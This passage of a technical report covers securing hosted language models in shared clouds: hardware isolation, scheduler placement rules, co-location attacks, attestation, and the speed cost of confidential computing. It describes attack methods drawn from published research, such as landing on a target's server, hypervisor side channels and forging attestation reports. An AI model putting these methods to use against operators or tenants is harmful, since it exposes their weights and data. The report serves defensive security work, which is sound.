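| Own GPU and own memory controller | Delays in the host's memory | Delays on any links and switches that tenants still share; flaws in the hypervisor |
| Own server | Contention inside the server and attacks from neighbouring virtual machines | Attacks over shared networks and storage; anything an earlier tenant left behind |
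| Own cluster and network | Other tenants' access over the network | Insiders, the operator and paying customers |

None of these rules stops customers of the same serving software from probing a shared prefix cache. A separate memory controller mainly helps models that keep sending data to the host's memory, like those Song and colleagues attacked.

Even a tenant with its own server may be exposed to others in the data centre. Jain and colleagues describe attackers who reach the server over the management network, which administrators use to control machines, or through badly separated memory that servers share over a fast network. They cite the XZ Utils backdoor, which an attacker hid in a compression program used by many Linux systems, as an example of how someone might get onto such a network. Where GPU links connect several servers, another tenant's GPU may also be able to reach the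 model's GPU memory directly.

Sharing hardware can cause harm even without an attacker. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that neighbouring workloads make response times less predictable, and that one faulty processor can silently corrupt several tenants' results.

### Container escapes and hypervisor flaws

A GPU partition protects a model only while other workloads on the server stay inside the software that confines them. Providers often run each tenant's program in a container, which packages the program with the files it needs. Containers on one server normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system. In a container escape, an attacker exploits a flaw in the kernel or in the software that sets up containers, and can then take over the whole server, including the driver that manages the GPU's partitions.

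GPU containers add another risk because privileged software has to connect each one to the GPU. In July 2025, the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use for this purpose. A malicious container built from a three-line file could take control of its host. NVIDIA released a fix, but on an unpatched server with several tenants, one tenant could have reached the others' data. If each tenant had its own server, the attacker would have gained control of a machine that held only their own work.

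Some providers put another layer between the container and the kernel. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this layer on Google's Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' containers on demand. The older version uses gVisor, a program that intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. The newer version runs each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and takes longer to start.

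Virtual machines are a stronger boundary, but they can fail too. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues used one virtual machine on Google's cloud to steal data from another by combining two processor flaws that seemed harmless separately. One of the flaws, L1 Terminal Fault, lets a virtual machine on older Intel processors read whatever is in the smallest cache of its core. Cloud providers responded by clearing that cache before a virtual machine runs and by not letting different customers share a core.

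However, the hypervisor still runs on the same core. The attacker asks it for a routine service in a way that makes the processor guess wrongly what comes next. The processor briefly loads data from a location the attacker has chosen, then discards the result, but a copy stays in the cache. A second thread of the attacker's virtual machine, running on the same core, reads the copy.

With this method, Hertogh and colleagues took an average of 15 hours to obtain the secret key that protects a web server's encrypted connections. They had permission from Google and AWS and attacked only their own virtual machines. On AWS, they reached some non-sensitive host data but no customer's memory, because AWS's hypervisor blocks its own access to most of that memory. Both companies have since installed a patch. Neither company's monitoring detected the tests, so a provider that relied on detection would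 have missed such an attack.

### How a scheduler enforces a rule

A provider can keep sensitive models on their own servers by dividing its servers into groups called node pools and reserving one pool for those models. Each job carries a trust label, such as "sensitive", "internal" or "external", and the scheduler assigns the job to the pool that matches its label.

Suppose an engineer at the company in the running example submits a job to start another copy of its model. The job needs two GPUs, and the engineer labels it as sensitive. Before the scheduler considers the job, an admission check looks up the weights file in a register of sensitive models and confirms that the label is right. If the engineer forgot the label, the check should reject the job. Without this check, a scheduler that treats unlabelled jobs as ordinary would send the weights to a server shared with unrelated workloads.

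The scheduler then considers only the sensitive pool. It finds a server where the company already runs three copies on six GPUs, so the new copy fits on the other two. Before the job starts, software on the server clears what the last job left in GPU memory, host memory and local disks, which prevents leaks like LeftoverLocals. If the cleaning fails halfway, the server should stay out of use until someone repairs it.

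A week later, the new copy stops and its two GPUs become free. An administrator repairing the pool has temporarily removed its restriction on outside jobs, though the labels still send the company's jobs to the right servers. When the stranger asks for two GPUs, the scheduler places his job beside the model, which breaks the rule even though all of the company's jobs are correctly placed.

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler for containers, has two settings that a provider needs in order to reserve servers for a sensitive model. A label can direct the model's jobs to a group of servers, and a "taint" on a server keeps away jobs that lack permission to use it. If a taint is removed and an outside job starts on the server, restoring the taint may not remove that job, because the usual kind of taint applies only to new jobs. A separate program should therefore regularly list the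 jobs on each server and check that they are allowed there.

Anyone who can change the trust labels can get around the rule, so customers should not choose their own labels, and two people should have to approve any change to the sensitive pool. An intruder who controls an ordinary server might also relabel it as part of the sensitive pool and wait for the scheduler to send it a model. Kubernetes can prevent servers from changing certain labels on themselves, but this helps only if the provider bases its pools on those labels.

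### How attackers land beside a target

The stranger in the example was lucky, but an attacker can also arrange to share a server with a chosen target. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues did this on Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines, in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009). They worked out from network addresses which part of the cloud a target was in and what type of machine it used. Then they exploited EC2's tendency to put virtual machines that started at about the same time on the same servers. By launching 20 machines soon after a target started, at a total cost of $2 an hour, they got one onto the target's server 40% of the time.

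Many services launch extra machines when traffic rises, so an attacker can send the target a burst of requests and then launch his own machines, without waiting for the target to restart. Launching machines blindly worked less well. Over 18 days, 1,785 attempts shared hardware with only 8.4% of 1,686 web servers.

Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, found that changes to cloud networks had made the address method useless, but that attackers could still exploit placement. As a yardstick, they calculated how often an attacker would succeed if the provider chose servers at random. If a victim's machines occupy $v$ of $N$ servers and the attacker launches $a$ machines, the chance of at least one match is

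$$1-\left(1-\frac{v}{N}\right)^a.$$

If machines are placed at random across 1,000 servers, ten attacking machines have about a 10% chance of sharing a server with at least one of ten victim machines. On Azure, attackers who launched ten machines just after the victim's ten succeeded every time. With random placement, they would have needed 688 machines to be almost certain of success, which would have cost about $114 more. On EC2, attacking machines launched at the same time as the victim's never shared a server with them, but those launched five minutes apart did so in 88% of attempts with 20 machines on each side, compared with 33% for random placement.

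Later studies looked at services that run short programs on demand and choose the server themselves. Attackers have less control over where their programs run on these services. In several tests, Zhao and colleagues failed to land on the target's server even with 4,800 copies of their program. Cloud Run normally kept each account's programs on a limited set of servers, but it spread copies to many more when a program seemed very busy. They therefore launched their programs repeatedly at ten-minute intervals until they occupied about half or more of the servers they had found in each of three data centres.

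In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) used similar bursts on Microsoft's Azure Functions. Their 64 programs reached an average of 230 servers. Each program identified its server by reading a counter in the processor and calculating when the machine had last started, which differs between servers.

| Study | Service | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Amazon EC2 | 40% chance of reaching a chosen machine | A few dollars |
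| Varadarajan and colleagues | EC2, Google and Azure | Up to 100% chance of reaching at least one victim machine | $0.14 to $8 a run |
| Zhao and colleagues | Google Cloud Run | Reached 61% to 100% of the victim's copies | $23 to $27 an attack |
| Shao and colleagues | Azure Functions | Reached at least one victim server in five out of five attempts | Under $25 for all experiments |

The results are not directly comparable, because reaching any one of a victim's machines is easier than reaching a particular one. The Azure Functions result also rests on only five attempts, so the true success rate could be as low as about 50%. In most of these tests, the researchers owned the victim's account and could check for a match directly, which is easier than recognising an uncooperative target, as a real attacker must. None of the attackers needed to break into anything. *Kumo* (2026), a simulator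 for studying such attacks, likewise assumes an attacker who sends only valid requests and cannot see where they run.

These studies also used conventional servers. GPU servers cost far more to rent, but there are fewer of them for an attacker to search. Suppose a cloud has 200 GPU servers with room for another tenant, and a sensitive model runs on three of them. If the scheduler chooses at random, 50 launches give the attacker a 53% chance of sharing a server with the model. At $3 a launch, that would cost $150.

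Ristenpart and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot rent space on a full server. If the company ran four copies of its model instead of three, the copies would occupy all eight of the server's GPUs, leaving none for the stranger to rent.

### What random placement and dedicated hosts change

Random placement stops an attacker from predicting where a target will run, but it also spreads the attacker's programs widely. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a random scheduler eventually placed one customer's programs on 981 of 1,000 servers. Predictable placement can be worse, because some schedulers group programs that need the same software so the server loads it only once. An attacker who knew which software the victim used could request the same software and land on the victim's server almost every time.

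Shao and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of servers that each customer uses. Their scheduler, Double-Dip, puts a new program on a server where that customer is already active. If none of those servers has room, it chooses the server with the fewest customers. In a simulation with 100 servers, five attacking accounts reached the victim 5.6% of the time under Double-Dip and 49.5% of the time under a scheduler modelled on Cloud Run's. With 50 accounts, the figures were 30.6% and 100%.

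Double-Dip barely changed how often a program could start quickly on a server that already had its software ready. In the largest test, that rate differed from the faster scheduler's by 0.39%. But a 30.6% chance of landing beside a sensitive model is still far too high, and more accounts would probably raise it. The method is better suited to reducing risk among ordinary customers than to protecting one valuable model.

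A provider puts only one customer's virtual machines on a dedicated host, so an attacker renting from the same provider can't be placed alongside them. Hertogh and colleagues used dedicated hosts for their tests so that no other customer's data would be at risk. AWS and Google confirmed that these machines have the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in how the companies assign virtual machines to them. The hypervisor is therefore no safer, and the customer depends on the scheduler to keep attackers off the machine.

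A dedicated server is expensive for a small service. Shao and colleagues estimated that handling 30 million short requests a year would cost about $17 a month on shared AWS servers and at least $323 on a dedicated one. On Azure, the estimates were about $33 and $444. A dedicated server may add less to the price of running a large language model, which may fill most of a server anyway.

### What exclusive servers cost

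Suppose a provider has servers with eight GPUs each. A sensitive model needs nine GPUs and other tenants need 15. If any workloads may share a server, the 24 GPUs they need fill exactly three servers. The model fills one server and takes one GPU in another, where other tenants use the remaining seven.

If the model must have its own servers, it needs two and leaves seven GPUs idle. The other tenants also need two and leave one GPU idle. The provider now runs four servers instead of three, so its hardware costs a third more.

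The provider can reduce the waste by filling the model's seven idle GPUs with trusted internal jobs, such as tests of its next model. If it had to run these jobs anyway, total demand is 31 GPUs, which would take four servers even if any workloads could share hardware. Keeping untrusted jobs off the model's servers therefore requires no extra servers.

| Policy | Servers | Idle GPUs | Who shares a server with the model |
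|---|---|---|---|
| Free sharing | 3 | 0 | Strangers |
| Separate memory controllers | 4 | 8 | Possibly strangers, on the other half of one server |
| Exclusive servers | 4 | 8 | Nobody |
| Exclusive servers filled with internal jobs | 4 | 1 | Trusted internal jobs |

The row for separate memory controllers assumes that each server has two controllers, with four GPUs attached to each. The model then needs three half-servers and the other tenants need four, for a total of seven. The provider still has to run a fourth server, but half of it is free for any new tenant. Exclusive servers are therefore the better choice unless the provider expects to rent out that half.

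The admission check should apply to internal jobs too. A researcher's experiment may include software downloaded from the internet, and malicious code in it could receive data over a covert channel or attempt a container escape. The provider should therefore exclude internal jobs that run unreviewed code. It also has to be able to quickly stop the ones it admits if the sensitive model needs more GPUs.

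The cost of exclusive servers depends mainly on how many separate groups the provider creates. If the model needed 900 GPUs and other tenants needed 1,500, exclusive use would raise the total from 300 eight-GPU servers to 301. In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues proposed letting customers pay for exclusive machines, and argued that with good planning the extra cost for each customer need never exceed one machine per machine type. But 20 customers with one-GPU models would need 20 exclusive servers instead of three shared ones.

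A small change in the number of GPUs a model needs can also change how many servers the provider needs. If engineers could fit the nine-GPU model onto eight, it would need only one exclusive server, and the provider would again need three in total.

### What clouds, governments and laboratories promise

Cloud companies rent out fractions of a GPU, whole GPUs, and servers with eight. Azure has offered virtual machines with a sixth of an NVIDIA A10, and in 2025 AWS introduced ones with an eighth of an L4. A customer who rents a full eight-GPU server normally gets it to itself, so large models often run on servers no other customer is using, even when no rule requires it.

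AWS makes unusually specific promises about how customers share its processors. According to *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, each virtual machine keeps its own processor cores for as long as it runs, except for the cheap "burstable" types. Different customers never share the smallest caches, which most processor attacks have targeted. On a typical server with two Intel processors, a virtual machine of half the maximum size also gets one processor's largest cache to itself. It would probably get that processor's memory controller too, which would block the channel found by Song and colleagues.

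Outsiders can rarely check such promises, so the tests by Hertogh and colleagues are valuable. Ali Saidi of AWS states in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the attack does not put customers' data at risk, and the tests support this. VUSec, the research group behind the attack, found in its disclosure report that customer data on Google's cloud was at direct risk before the fix. VUSec praised both companies for allowing the research and suspects that clouds with closed security policies put their users at greater risk.

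Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS has also begun to prove mathematically that parts of its software isolate customers correctly. A proof is stronger than a test because it covers every case within its assumptions. But these proofs are about the hypervisor, and timing leaks can occur even when the hypervisor works perfectly, because they come from hardware that virtual machines share.

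A 2011 system called HomeAlone was meant to let customers detect uninvited virtual machines on a server by their effects on its cache, but by 2015 Varadarajan and colleagues considered it ineffective in modern clouds. A customer with a dedicated host therefore mostly has to trust the provider's records.

Government guidance is less specific about which workloads may share hardware. In 2024, the NSA and its partners advised organisations to run AI models in hardened containers or virtual machines and to keep stored weights in a separate, tightly restricted area. A model deployed this way could still share a server with other workloads. The US Defense Department has been stricter about its own data. For its more sensitive unclassified work, it has required cloud providers to use hardware physically separate from the hardware used by non-federal tenants.

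RAND's highest security level and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues come closest to requiring a separate cluster and network, but neither requires an isolated network for models that customers can query. A provider with a public API therefore has to decide for itself how much of the serving system to separate.

AI laboratories have published little about who may share their servers. In 2024, OpenAI called for data-centre infrastructure that would prevent an attacker inside one tenant from reaching weights in another. This request to the industry did not commit OpenAI to any rules about where its own models run. The controls Anthropic announced in May 2025 mainly limit who can use the weights and how fast data can leave. Customers cannot tell whether either company follows strict placement rules in private.

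### How strict the rule should be

Hardware and cloud companies often consider these leaks minor, as NVIDIA did with those on its GH200. Microsoft did not classify the findings of Shao and colleagues as a vulnerability because it already had defences against side channels. Google treated the placement attack on Cloud Run as a risk of abuse and passed it to its Trust & Safety team.

The companies have a point, since an attacker has to get his program onto the same hardware as the target and then extract something useful despite interference from other programs. Suppose he has a 50% chance of sharing hardware with a suitable model, and his measurements then work two times in three, the rate Song and colleagues achieved on larger models. Each attempt has a one in three chance of success. But if an attempt costs only a few dollars, he can keep trying, and after five independent attempts his chance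 of at least one success is 87%.

Researchers have also overcome some of the practical obstacles. In *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a leak between customers on Cloud Run. They note that cloud companies had doubted whether attackers could both reach a target and overcome the noise on a busy server. Google took *Rain* seriously and paid its researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given.

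Rules that separate only the parts known to leak also go out of date. NVIDIA says it has closed one leak between GPU partitions, but researchers, including Nazaraliyev and colleagues, have since found others. A provider that relies on partitions has to respond to each discovery. Giving a model its own server protects it in advance, because no neighbour shares that server to exploit the next leak.

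For a model that fills several servers, exclusive use adds at most about one server to each pool, so the provider can afford it without deciding how serious each possible leak is. Exclusive use is harder to justify for a model that needs only one GPU, because its owner would have to pay for the other seven in the server. If the model's weights are public and its prompts are not confidential, a partition on a recent GPU is probably enough. If it handles the clinic's patient notes, the provider could put it on a server with other trusted jobs and split the cost among them.

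## Encrypted accelerator memory and remote attestation

A dedicated server keeps other tenants off the model's hardware, but the data centre's owner can still read the model's memory through the hypervisor. Confidential computing uses hardware features to block such reads. It also lets the company check a machine's settings remotely, through attestation, before sending it anything valuable.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

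Suppose the encrypted weights are already on the rented server, and the company keeps the decryption key in a key service somewhere else. The model then starts in five steps:

1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine. It encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives and records a fingerprint of the software it loads. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
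2. The GPU starts in confidential mode, which blocks outside software from reading its memory. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on keys and encrypt the data they exchange.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report on their firmware and settings. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA builds into the chip and that software cannot read.
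4. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the reports with a list of known good values.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the decryption key to the protected virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.

An attacker could save a valid report and present it later from another machine. To prevent this, the key service can send a new random number each time and accept only a report that includes it. The check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay customers' requests. But if someone later finds a flaw in the approved driver, the server already has the key, and the company has to restart the model with a corrected driver.

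Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory, though people often describe it as encrypted. Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control who can read the memory but leave its contents unencrypted. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, agree about Hopper's H100 but write that Blackwell does encrypt its memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the slowdown from confidential computing on Blackwell to communication between chips. This fits Jain and colleagues' account but doesn't settle the question, since hardware might encrypt memory too quickly to cause a measurable delay.

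### Refusing the key to the wrong machine

The key service can enforce part of a sharing rule. For example, it can require confidential mode to be on, debugging to be off and the driver to be an approved version. If an administrator at the data centre switches confidential mode off, the next report will show the change and the key service will withhold the key, leaving the server with 400 gigabytes of data it cannot decrypt. This check works even if the scheduler has put the model on the wrong machine.

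The condition can also limit which workloads share a GPU with the model. Chrapek and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential mode did not support MIG partitions, so a key service that required this mode would also have kept the model off a partitioned GPU.

An attestation report covers the protected virtual machine and its GPUs, but not the rest of the server. It doesn't show who rents the other GPUs, whether their programs use the same memory controller, or which devices share a PCIe switch. If the stranger rents the two spare GPUs, the model's reports look the same as before. The company could prevent this by renting all eight GPUs, checking their identities against an inventory of the server, and requiring a valid report from each. That would leave no GPU for the stranger, although he might still rent a virtual machine that uses only the CPU.

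新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October. The product combines attestation with a dedicated server, and is for developers of leading models who use other companies' hardware. The developer operates and verifies the software environment, and the server's owner has no trusted role in it.

Other companies are trying to standardise the conditions for releasing a key. The security firm OPAQUE has published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it did not test whether the scheme works on actual servers.

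### What remains exposed

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or timing. The CPU sends each prompt to the GPU, and the GPU sends tokens back as it produces them. These transfers pass through buffers in ordinary host memory, so an operator could probably estimate the length of prompts and answers by watching how much encrypted data arrives there and when.

Neighbours can also still measure delays. NVIDIA disables its usual GPU event timers and kernel profiler in confidential mode to reduce timing leaks, but Asad and Grunseid could still time their work with another GPU clock. The attack by Song and colleagues times only the attacker's own memory reads, so encrypting the victim's data would not obviously stop it. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leaks from language models as an open problem for confidential computing.

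Attestation also doesn't make the approved software safe. If the serving software lets customers share a prefix cache, the law firm can probe the clinic's prompts while every attestation report remains valid. Chrapek and colleagues point out that TDX requires trusting the virtual machine's whole operating system, so a flaw in any of its services could expose the model. An employee who can edit the list of approved software could add a version that copies the weights, so changes to the list need two-person approval, like changes to the sensitive server pool.

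### How much speed it costs

Chrapek and colleagues found that confidential mode reduced an H100's throughput by 4% to 8% when it ran Llama 2 with seven billion weights. The penalty shrank as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the newer H200 with an eight-billion-weight model. Results from other tests range from almost no loss to more than a third:

| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
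|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights, various batches and prompts | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion weights, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion weights, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion weights, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights, modified software | Under 1% in the main test |
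| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights, long answers | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) gives its results as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference in speed by the slower speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. The paper's percentages are useful for planning because they show how much extra hardware the same work needs. A service that fills 100 ordinary GPUs would need about 118 confidential ones for the Mistral model and 121 for Qwen3. The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

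Software accounts for much of the variation. Asad and Grunseid found that every kernel launch takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because the processor has to encrypt the command. In one test, the model needed about 185 launches for each step of its answer, which adds

$$185\times12\text{ microseconds}\approx2.2\text{ milliseconds}.$$

A step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay cut throughput by a third. A larger batch spreads the same delay over more tokens. The software can also record a sequence of kernels and launch them together, which removes most of the delay.

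The loss of 34% to 39% had another cause. The serving software normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts its next step. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and made other changes, after which the loss was usually below 1%. They measured the two losses on different models, so the comparison is not exact, but they confirmed that the change restored normal speed per token.

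When a model spans several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes a slowdown that better software can't fully remove. Most of the slowdown comes from processing the prompt, so it matters less when answers are long. For MiniMax-M2.7, the performance loss was 14.4% with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers. The loss for the clinic's short summaries would probably be closer to 14.4%. Training steps took 11% to 13% longer, or 24% longer in a test with 8-bit numbers.

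Confidential mode may slow models more when they use the host's memory. In one test, data moved from the host to a B200 GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 normally. The difference hardly matters for a model that loads once and stays on the GPU, but it would badly slow a model that keeps part of its weights in host memory.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but the average loss across its 14 published tests was about 4%, so 98% is one of the better results. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both have an interest in low reported losses. Jain and colleagues, who propose an alternative, estimate the loss at 10% to 20%, but one of the two studies they cite, by Chrapek and colleagues, found 4% to 8% on the H100.

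A small model with few users can be cheaper to run on a CPU than on a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU, which encrypts its memory. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, or when prompts became much longer.

### Support on different GPUs

| NVIDIA generation | Protection across several GPUs |
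|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine, without encryption on the NVLinks |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight GPUs, with encrypted NVLinks |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors |

All three generations can also protect a single GPU. NVIDIA's notes for driver release 580 list only modes that give a virtual machine whole GPUs, so a small tenant could not buy a protected fraction of a GPU. That makes confidential computing more expensive for small models.

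Hopper's eight-GPU mode gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. No other tenant can use the links between the GPUs, but the data on those links is unencrypted, so someone with physical access might still read it.

Protecting a model is harder when it runs on several servers. Jain and colleagues note that NVIDIA's encryption doesn't cover the network between racks, so the provider has to encrypt that traffic itself. On Asad and Grunseid's system, confidential mode also prevented network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data had to pass through the processor. This makes it harder to run prefill and decode on separate servers. A newer standard, TDISP, would allow protected direct transfers, but their system did not yet support it.

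### Physical attacks

In 2025, academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on processors' protected memory. In each, the attacker puts a small device between the processor and a memory module. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the others. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 servers and affected both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

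TEE.fail is the most serious attack for hosted models because it extracted keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can forge a report for an unprotected virtual machine, and the company's key service would accept the report and send the decryption key. A genuine GPU report doesn't prevent this, because the GPU relies on the processor to protect the virtual machine that controls the GPU.

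The attacker has to open the server and control its system software, so the data centre's owner could carry out the attack but the stranger who rents two GPUs could not. Intel and AMD replied that these features are not designed to prevent such physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA said that physical security measures reduce the risk to its GPUs.

Confidential computing therefore protects much better against an operator who uses only software than against one who tampers with the hardware. The company can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to processors in data centres with good physical security. It also has to account for attackers who measure power use or electromagnetic emissions, which Wang and Oswald consider easier to observe on GPUs than on conventional processors.

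### CloakLM: rearranging the weights

CloakLM, developed by Jain and colleagues, is designed to make stolen GPU memory hard to use. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in order, in large continuous blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across physical memory in two-megabyte pages. The serving software keeps a map of the pages, so the model runs normally. CloakLM also fills idle capacity on the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over the connection.

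Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. Without it, an attacker with a memory dump reconstructed 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the attacker could not reconstruct more than 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra PCIe traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. They also tested CloakLM against an attacker who intercepts PCIe traffic, but simulated that attack because they didn't have the equipment to carry it out.

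CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers, but it increased loading time by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, so the company's model would take more than seven minutes longer to start. Rearranging the pages takes about another 1.5 seconds per GPU, and a provider that does this often while the model is running will slow its service.

| Attacker | Confidential computing | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
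| Operator who controls the hypervisor | Blocks direct reads | No protection |
| Someone who intercepts PCIe traffic | Encrypts the data | Hides the order of the layers |
| Someone who copies raw GPU memory with a hardware probe | May leave the weights readable | Scatters the weights |

CloakLM assumes that the attacker cannot control the server's operating system or hypervisor and cannot read the map of the pages, so it does not cover the operator in the running example. It also might not stop the GPUBreach attack, which targets the GPU's page tables, because those tables contain such a map. The attacker in the memory test tried different page orders until the model produced a known answer, and a more sophisticated attacker might find pages that belong together by comparing patterns in the unencrypted weights. CloakLM is therefore more useful as an addition to confidential computing than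 as a replacement for it.

### Use in production

Apple is the most prominent user of confidential GPUs. NVIDIA announced in 2026 that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, had expanded to Google Cloud and was using Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Google Cloud also offers confidential virtual machines with a single H100, which Wang and colleagues used for their tests.

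Some companies use confidential computing to deploy their models on customers' premises. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights and business data, and that the speech company Deepgram uses it with the security firm Fortanix to protect voice models and recordings. These examples come from NVIDIA's marketing, which doesn't include the number of servers involved or the settings that the companies' key services check. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes how a provider could use confidential computing, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic runs Claude this way.

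A 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC suggests wider use, with 18% of organisations running confidential computing in production and 57% testing it. VentureBeat names the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, as a partner in the research. The figures cover confidential computing in general, so they don't show how many organisations protect AI models on GPUs. Jain and colleagues write that most models still run without confidential computing.

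A company that uses confidential computing may not use it everywhere. Support varies between accelerators, and elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre where a company deploys them. If the company protects its model on a rented server but runs another copy on older GPUs without confidential mode, a thief can steal the weights from those GPUs.
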